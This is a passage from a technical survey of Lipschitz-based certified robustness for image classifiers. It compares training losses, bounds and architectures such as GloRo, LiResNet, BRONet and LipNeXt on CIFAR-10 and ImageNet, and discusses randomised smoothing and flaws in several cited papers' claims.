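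The local bound can replace the global one in existing losses. The following results are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, on networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Loss | Activation | Bound | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin | ReLU | global | 63.1% | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| GloRo | ReLU | global | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
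| GloRo | capped ReLU | local | 76.4% | 69.2% | 51.3% |
| BCP | ReLU | global, with intervals | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| BCP | capped ReLU | local | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| GloRo | MinMax | global | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| BCP | capped MinMax | local | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

With ReLUs, the local bound raised CRA by two or three points and ordinary accuracy by five or six. Switching the GloRo network from ReLU to MinMax raised CRA by nine points without local information. The loss also mattered, since GloRo and Lipschitz-margin training both use a global bound but differ by eleven points. The local figures are the best of three runs, and BCP with the local bound and capped ReLUs averaged 54.0%.

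An epoch of training took 70 seconds with the local bound, 26 with BCP, 6.5 with GloRo and 1,369 with Wong and Kolter's method. Much of the local bound's extra time over BCP and GloRo goes into power iteration, because every image has its own reduced matrices. Huang and colleagues store a starting vector for each image and layer. When they instead started from random vectors and ran only two iterations, the network reached 76.7% accuracy but a CRA of 0.5%. Two iterations had underestimated the norms throughout training, so training never forced the network to become as flat as the estimates implied. Ten iterations from random vectors brought the CRA back to 51.6%.

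The local bound helped mainly by changing what the network learned during training. Applying it to an already trained BCP network raised CRA only from 51.3% to 51.8%. On the network trained with local bounds, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the images, and another 35.2% were misclassified or successfully attacked. Only the remaining 13.8% needed a local calculation, which certified about a quarter of them.

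Huang and colleagues also tried a penalty to increase the number of constant neurons. It raised CRA on TinyImageNet from 19.9% to 20.7%, and they did not use it on the other datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network had a smaller bound than the BCP network even though it had more varying neurons, apparently because training had removed the rows and columns that contributed most to it.

### Maximising the radius itself

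Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo compare scores at a fixed ε. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, add the certified radius of each correctly classified image to the loss directly. They replace the minimum over all rivals with a smooth lower bound,

R_t(x) = −(1/t) · log Σ_{i≠c} e^{−t·[f_c(x) − f_i(x)]/L_ci},

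where L_ci bounds the slope of f_c − f_i, and reward large values of it alongside the cross-entropy loss. A larger t brings R_t closer to the true minimum.

In the earlier example where ship limits the radius, the quotients of margin and slope bound are 2 for dog and 0.6 for ship. The smooth version of the minimum is 0.38 for t = 1 and 0.60 for t = 10. Both classes contribute to it, but ship has more weight. Multiplying all scores by 5 changes neither quotient, so rescaling cannot improve this term.

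"Dynamic" refers to prioritizing images near the decision boundary as that boundary moves during training. Earlier work recommended a strictly convex penalty on small radii, which rises more and more steeply as an image gets closer to the boundary. Fazlyab and colleagues found no significant benefit from strict convexity and used a linear function.

They also improve the global bound. A ReLU equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. The first part is linear, so the weight matrices on either side can be multiplied together before taking the norm. The second part has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. For a network with one hidden layer, input weights W_0 and output weights W_1, the bound is

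½‖W_1W_0‖ + ½‖W_1‖·‖W_0‖.

The bound never exceeds the product of the norms, and a recursive version covers deeper networks. In the earlier example of two units that cancel, W_1W_0 is zero, so the bound falls from 2 to 1. LipSDP gives the same value here, but it requires solving a semidefinite program.

On the MNIST network that Fazlyab and colleagues trained, the product of norms with the factor √2 gave an average slope bound of 2,760 for the difference between two scores. The new bound with the same factor gave 420, and applying it to each pair of classes separately gave 64. Only the last layer differs between pairs, so most of the computation can be shared. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of classes, which they list as a limitation of the method.

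With ordinary ReLUs, their six-plus-two-layer CIFAR-10 network reached 74.8% accuracy and 64.2% CRA, more than any network in the previous table. A better global bound helped more here than local bounds had, although the loss also changed. On MNIST they report 63.4%, 7.5 points above the best earlier result in their comparison. But that comparison uses the GloRo network with ReLUs, and Leino and colleagues had published 62.8%, less than one point lower. On TinyImageNet the method did worse than its predecessors, reaching 18.0% against 23.4% for the local bound with MinMax, although they describe the results as "on par".

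### Is a global constant good enough?

Hein and Andriushchenko were right that global Lipschitz constants are too loose to be useful for deep networks trained in the usual way. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the architecture above, Huang and colleagues obtained a global bound of 1.5 billion and a local bound of 480 million, which is no more useful. Adversarial training lowered these bounds to about 23,000 and 18,000, but they still could not certify any image.

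Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the coarseness comes from. They broke down the gap between the certified radius and the distance that an attack needs on their MNIST networks into three factors:

| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms instead of the steepest slope found anywhere | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Steepest slope anywhere instead of near the image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
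| Slope near the image instead of the attack distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

On the ordinary network, almost all the looseness in the bound came from multiplying the layer norms, and very little from using a global constant. The factor of 1.13 is probably too small, because a search can miss the steepest points, especially far from the data. Even so, the table suggests that the 2017 objection combined two problems, a global constant and a crude way of bounding it. Both problems were much smaller after training with the bound in the loss.

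Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε for a two-class classifier, there is another classifier whose global constant certifies the same points at the same radius with the same labels. Two points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and need both labels. The new classifier gives every location the label of the nearest point in the set. Its margin is the distance to the nearest place where the label changes, with a minus sign for one of the classes. This margin has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, and each point in the set is more than ε from a change of label, so the global constant certifies them all.

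The proof replaces the original classifier with a nearest-neighbour rule, which may classify new images poorly. Any two-class classifier could avoid this problem by using its own signed distance to the decision boundary as the margin, which would leave every decision unchanged. Brau and colleagues note that the distance to the boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere and is the largest possible certificate. With this margin, the global Lipschitz constant would be 1 and would certify the exact distance for every input. For example, replacing the margin tanh(100y) with y raises the radius certified by the global constant at y = 1 from 0.01 to 1.

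The theorem's conclusion is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the functions it proves to exist. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this and measured the gap in practice. On their CIFAR-10 network, the global bound was 15.8, the steepest slope they found anywhere was 11.0, and the steepest slopes they found near the test images averaged 3.7. In the theorem's ideal case, all three would be equal. On TinyImageNet, the average near the images was 6% of the global bound.

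Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, accept that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist but criticise the methods for computing the constant. According to Leino and colleagues, Huster et al. also found in experiments that penalising the weight norms of a two-layer network gave poor results on MNIST.

The absolute value |x| is a simple example of the difficulty. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, and no other weights in such a network give a smaller product. A network of this kind trained to keep the product at 1 therefore cannot represent |x|, even though the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

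There are two ways around this limit. One is to sort the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) with MinMax and divide the difference of the results by √2, which gives |x| with two matrices of norm 1. The other is to keep the ReLUs and use the bound of Fazlyab and colleagues. Here W_1W_0 is zero, so the bound is ½ · 2 = 1, which is exact. This may explain why MinMax improved the GloRo networks so much and why Fazlyab and colleagues could do well without it.

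Huster and colleagues' criticism applies only partly to networks trained on the bound. The steepest slope found on GloRo networks was 83% of the global bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on TinyImageNet. Leino and colleagues estimate that dividing by the observed slope instead of the global bound would raise CRA on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. A better global bound could not raise this network's CRA any further, because the true Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than an observed slope.

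Later work has mostly kept the global constant and changed the layers so that the product of their norms stays close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out that this product can be tight when all weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so, since such matrices preserve lengths. They also report that several kinds of initially non-orthogonal layers become nearly orthogonal during Lipschitz-based training. They describe underfitting as the remaining difficulty, even on a dataset as small as CIFAR-100.

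## What ImageNet costs and what has been certified there

Almost every calculation in the earlier sections is larger on ImageNet. Each image has 999 rival classes and 150,528 values, and the training set contains about 1.28 million images. The corresponding figures for MNIST are 9, 784 and 60,000. Some methods become far too slow at this size. Others stay fast but certify radii too small to be useful, and more computing time would not enlarge them.

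### Counting the operations

The next table shows the work for one ImageNet image. The totals in the first two rows include 20 steps of binary search over the radius.

| Calculation | Unit of work | Per rival class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bound | pairs of training images, per radius | 1.6 trillion | 33 quadrillion |
| Bound for 1,024 hidden units | pairs of units, per radius | 1.0 million | 21 billion |
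| CLEVER | sampled gradients | 512,000 | 511 million |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | input gradients, per training update | – | 1,000 |

On MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko's kernel bound sums over 3.6 billion pairs for each rival class and radius. Across all rival classes and radii, an ImageNet image needs about 50,000 times as many terms as an MNIST image. At ten trillion terms per second, one ImageNet image would take most of an hour, and the 50,000 validation images would take more than five years.

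Hein and Andriushchenko's bound for networks with one hidden layer takes much less computation. At the same speed, computing it for all 50,000 images would take under two minutes. But a network with one hidden layer is too weak a classifier for ImageNet, and the formula does not extend to deeper networks.

CLEVER works on deep networks, but scoring one image against all 999 other ImageNet classes would take 17 days for MobileNet and 51 days for Inception-v3 at the speeds Weng and colleagues measured on one graphics card.

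On ImageNet, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty requires 1,000 gradients per update. If each took as long as an ordinary update, Finlay and Oberman's 20-hour training run would take more than two years. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because the random estimate described earlier replaces the 1,000 gradients with one.

### Why more time is not enough

On MNIST, the adversarial perturbations for the kernel classifiers were at least 33 times as long as the certified radii. A faster computer would produce these radii sooner but would not make them larger. More samples can make a CLEVER score more stable, but the score is still not a proof of robustness.

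The product of the layer norms takes almost no time to compute, but it certified a radius of only about 0.00001 for AlexNet. Branching on undecided neurons tightens the bound but takes more computing time, and the number of cases can double with every neuron.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not help much with an ordinarily trained network. In the example from Brau and colleagues, the margin of a ResNet-56 falls to zero within 0.07 of the image, so no valid certificate can exceed 0.07. Certifying larger radii requires training a different network.

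### Certifying with one forward pass

Building every layer with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1 avoids these obstacles. The product of the constants is then also at most 1, and the certified radius is the smallest margin divided by √2.

One forward pass of the network produces all the scores, and comparing the predicted class with the other 999 takes only 999 subtractions. A bound on the denominator in Theorem 2.1 is known before any image is evaluated, so there is no need to maximise over a ball or search over R.

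A radius of 36/255, the usual test size, requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41. Such margins are hard to reach if the layers shrink their inputs. If each of 32 layers shortened the difference between two images by a tenth, only 3% of that difference would remain in the scores. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector.

### Orthogonal layers and their cost

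An ordinary gradient step leaves an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal. One solution is to train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one whenever the network runs. The Cayley transform, for example, takes a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and returns (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. For A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the result has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), a rotation by 90°.

The constraint can also be looser. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1 by dividing column i of the weight matrix W by the square root of Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij. This rescaling leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged and also applies to convolutions.

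Exact orthogonality is harder to achieve for a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. An orthogonal kernel does not make the whole operation orthogonal. The Fourier transform splits a convolution with wrap-around edges into one matrix per spatial frequency, each acting on the channels (the values stored at each position). For a grid of s × s positions with c channels, all s² of these c × c matrices must be orthogonal.

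*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the computational requirements of several constructions. The table applies them to one layer with a 16 × 16 grid and 588 channels, the dimensions of LiResNet's ImageNet layers. LOT is an earlier method that computes a matrix square root by Newton's method, with ten steps in this table. BRO is the paper's own method.

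| Construction | Multiplications to make the layer orthogonal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2.1 trillion | 4s²c³ · steps |
| Cayley | 52 billion | s²c³ |
| BRO at half rank | 26 billion | s²c³/2 |

An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution of this size takes about 100 billion multiplications for 128 images, so LOT adds about twenty times as many to every update. It must also store about 3.5 billion intermediate numbers per layer, or 14 gigabytes in single precision, and its developers recommend double precision. At the full resolution of 224 × 224 positions, the same number of channels would require 196 times as many matrices. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports that networks with orthogonal kernels do not easily fit into memory for such images.

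### LiResNet

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced LiResNet, a GloRo network trained with the EMMA loss. Its layer norms are therefore measured by power iteration during training, and its layers are not forced to be orthogonal.

The main change is to the residual block, the standard component of very deep networks. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where x is its input and g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction where the block stretches most, which is unlikely in high dimensions. For example, if g rotates every vector by 90° and halves its length, the bound is 1.5, but the true constant is √1.25, or about 1.12. Over 12 such blocks, the product of the bounds is about 130, and the product of the true constants is about 3.8.

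LiResNet replaces g with a single convolution and puts the activation function after the addition. The block x + Conv(x) is then itself a convolution, with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can measure its norm directly, without the triangle inequality.

This made deeper networks worthwhile, up to a point. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's CRA from 65.5% to 66.6%, while a conventional residual network stayed at about 60%. A plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 layers to 59.2% with 12, and its training did not converge with 18. LiResNet gained nothing between 30 and 36 blocks.

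For ImageNet, the first layer cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which reduces the grid to 16 × 16 positions. After 400 epochs on eight A100 graphics cards, the network had 45.6% ordinary accuracy and 35.0% CRA at a radius of 36/255. According to the paper, this was the first deterministic certification result on ImageNet and the first of any kind to cover the whole validation set. Certifying all 50,000 images took less than a minute.

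The number of classes was a larger problem than computing time. At radius 1, going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered both accuracy and CRA by about 30%, while the accuracy of an ordinarily trained LiResNet fell by only 10%. Certification at radius ε requires images with different labels to be at least 2ε apart. Many ImageNet images are mislabelled or show several objects, so some of the shortfall in CRA may be unavoidable for any classifier.

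The 2023 paper also tested transformers, the architecture of the strongest ordinary image classifiers. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because the weights it applies to the input depend on that input. The replacements for it either had loose bounds or did not use attention. The best one reached 63.3% CRA on CIFAR-10, about three points below LiResNet.

### BRONet

Lai and colleagues build orthogonal matrices from a smaller free matrix V with the formula

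W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it preserves lengths. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W maps (1, 0) to (0, −1). The calculation requires one small matrix inversion per frequency and no iterative approximation. By contrast, LOT's Newton steps can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix, and another method, SOC, cuts off an infinite series, so its Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.

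The disadvantage is that W is always symmetric, so no choice of V produces a rotation by 90°. A square invertible V produces only −I. Lai and colleagues found little loss from this restriction. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic training images, they put seven kinds of layer into the same basic architecture, and the CRA at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO was highest, but LiResNet's unconstrained layers reached 78.1%. The comparison is slightly uneven because some of the other Fourier-based networks were given fewer layers so that they would fit into memory.

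BRONet for ImageNet has eight BRO layers, but its first seven layers are unconstrained layers with measured norms, as in LiResNet, because this worked better. A retrained LiResNet reached 35.3% CRA. The logit annealing loss added 1.3 points, a new pooling layer 0.5 and the BRO layers another 0.5. Two million synthetic training images from a diffusion model then added 3.1 points. The orthogonal layers therefore account for only a small part of BRONet's improvement.

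### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training instead of converting them whenever the network runs. LipNeXt starts with an orthogonal matrix X, and each update multiplies it by another orthogonal matrix:

X_new = X · exp(A), with Aᵀ = −A.

The matrix A contains the optimiser's step. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation, and a small step gives a rotation by a small angle.

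Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of its power series are enough. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, this approximation of a rotation by θ stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8. When θ = 0.03, the error is one part in ten million per update, or about 0.01% after a thousand updates in the same direction. At the end of each epoch, a singular value decomposition replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix, removing the accumulated error.

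These updates work for matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It moves information between positions by shifting some channels one position up, down, left or right, with wrap-around at the edges. A shift only reorders numbers, so it preserves length and requires no multiplications. Each block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X now stands for the features, R and M are orthogonal matrices acting on the channels, S is the shift, and p and b are learned offsets. The activation function σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, shifting a quarter of the channels gave 73.2% CRA at 36/255. Without shifts the figure was 53.6%, and shifting every channel gave 67.4%.

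Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that a length-preserving convolution within a single channel must be a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem is false as stated, because the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length on a row of four pixels with wrap-around. The proof relies on an unjustified assumption that all non-zero weights are equal. The result holds for kernels no wider than half the image, which covers the 3 × 3 kernels that the shifts replace.

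### The ImageNet results

Each pair in the next table gives ordinary accuracy and then CRA, both in per cent. The times come from Hu and colleagues and are for a machine with eight H100 graphics cards. LiResNet++ is a 2024 refinement of LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 | 5.3 |
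| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 | 17.8 |

The parameter count for LiResNet comes from the original paper, but Hu and colleagues list 51 million. LipNeXt, from January 2026, has the highest CRA at both radii and is the newest image classification architecture that Brau and colleagues describe.

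At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is only half a point ahead in CRA of the BRONet trained with synthetic images, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. Its lead in ordinary accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points. At radius 1, LipNeXt is eight points ahead of LiResNet, but the table has no BRONet result for that radius. The results for the two radii come from separately trained networks, so no single LipNeXt has both 57.0% accuracy and 22.4% CRA at radius 1.

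Doubling LipNeXt's parameters added 0.9 points of CRA at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at the larger radius. In a separate test with 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, each doubling of parameters by widening the layers added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth beyond 64 blocks did not help. If every further doubling added 0.9 points at 36/255, reaching a CRA of 50% would require about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion parameters.

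LipNeXt trains quickly for its size because it uses only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run reliably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at higher precision. Training the larger LipNeXt for 400 epochs, as was done for LiResNet and BRONet, would take about five days on eight H100 cards.

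A deterministic certificate also depends on a correct program. LiResNet's radii are valid only if power iteration has run long enough. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's use of reduced precision makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They also report that a formal verification project by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for GloRo networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A verified certifier would make the ImageNet figures more trustworthy, although these errors do not show that the figures are wrong.

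### What the radii mean in pixels

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness steps in one value, or of one step in each of up to 1,296 values, which is less than 1% of the values in an ImageNet image. If the change is spread evenly over the whole image, each value can change by less than a tenth of a step.

A radius of 1 covers a one-step change in up to 65,025 values, or 43% of the image. A one-step change in every value has an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, which is outside that radius. A change within either radius is therefore far below what a person would notice when it is spread over the picture.

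The radius of 36/255 is also conventional for CIFAR-10, where it is a stricter test. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of this size changes each value by about two thirds of a 1/255 step, seven times as much as on ImageNet.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates lag behind

The ImageNet results in the table all use ℓ2 perturbations. Converting them to ℓ∞ divides their radii by 388, so a radius of 1 becomes 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used to test their gradient penalty, can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1. This is 43 times the radius at which LipNeXt has 41.2% CRA.

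Designing the layers for ℓ∞ would avoid the conversion, but orthogonal matrices can have ℓ∞ constants above 1. A rotation by 45° has an ℓ2 constant of 1 and an ℓ∞ constant of √2, so the product of the ℓ∞ constants over 32 such layers would be 65,536. The only linear maps that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every vector are those that reorder the coordinates or change their signs. These maps leave almost nothing to learn, so a trainable ℓ∞ layer with a constant of 1 has to shrink some vectors.

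Accurate ℓ∞ networks may still be possible. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that networks with sorting activations and suitably constrained weights can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function in the ℓ∞ setting. The theorem does not provide a way to train such a network on ImageNet.

### Comparison with randomised smoothing

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* acknowledges that randomised smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than LiResNet at the same ℓ2 radius, but gives no figures. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz-based networks, so their results do not show how much of this gap remains.

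Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p_A the probability that the base network assigns the most common class to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. After Ψ⁻¹ rescales the probabilities, each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base network. The noise therefore provides the bound that LipNeXt gets from its layers. The freedom to use any architecture is a plausible reason for smoothing's higher certified accuracy.

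The disadvantage of smoothing is that it needs many samples, usually 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The chance that a certificate is false is then usually set to at most 0.1%. Certifying the full validation set this way takes five billion forward passes instead of 50,000. At LiResNet's speed, that could take up to 69 days instead of one minute, so studies of smoothing usually test 500 or 1,000 ImageNet images.

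The number of samples grows only logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls, not exponentially as the 2023 paper states. If the classifier assigns every noisy copy the same class, about 300 copies certify a radius of 2σ with an error probability of 0.1%, and about 600 certify it with an error probability of one in a million. The number rises much faster with the radius. At an error probability of 0.1%, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

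Hu and colleagues consider even a small error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses. But the rate is easy to lower, so the computation needed for sampling is the stronger objection. Ordinary use requires it too, since every prediction takes a majority vote over samples, while a Lipschitz-based network needs only one pass.

### The 2025 subspace method

Some work reports Lipschitz bounds on ImageNet without certifying any images. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to 63% accuracy, higher than LipNeXt's 57.0%. They report a global Lipschitz bound of 65,464 but no certified radius or CRA. With that bound, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.0001. This is less than a thirtieth of the smallest change a stored image can undergo, which is one brightness step in a single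 value. Certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 13,000.

The bound may also be too small. For each layer with weight matrix W, the method looks for a number τ such that √τ is at least the spectral norm of W, then multiplies the values of √τ. To save time, it does not check W itself but WG, where G is a random matrix with few columns that stays fixed during training. The training penalty is the size of the positive part of

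GᵀWᵀWG − τI.

ul Abdeen and colleagues state that the resulting bound holds with high probability. Their argument would need W to be independent of G, but training adjusts W to reduce a penalty that contains G. The weights can therefore grow without penalty in any direction perpendicular to the columns of G. For example, if G is the single column (1, 0) and W is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the method measures a norm of 1, while the true norm is 100. Computing each layer's spectral norm after training would correct this error.

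Even a corrected bound would be only a product of layer norms. The paper's theorem equates this product with the LipSDP bound, but the earlier network with two cancelling units is a counterexample, with a product of 2 and a LipSDP bound of 1. The method does use less time and memory than a competing semidefinite method. Training took 26 minutes and 5.4 gigabytes, compared with more than eight hours and 117 gigabytes. The competing method's bound of 52,546 is also far too large to certify a useful radius.
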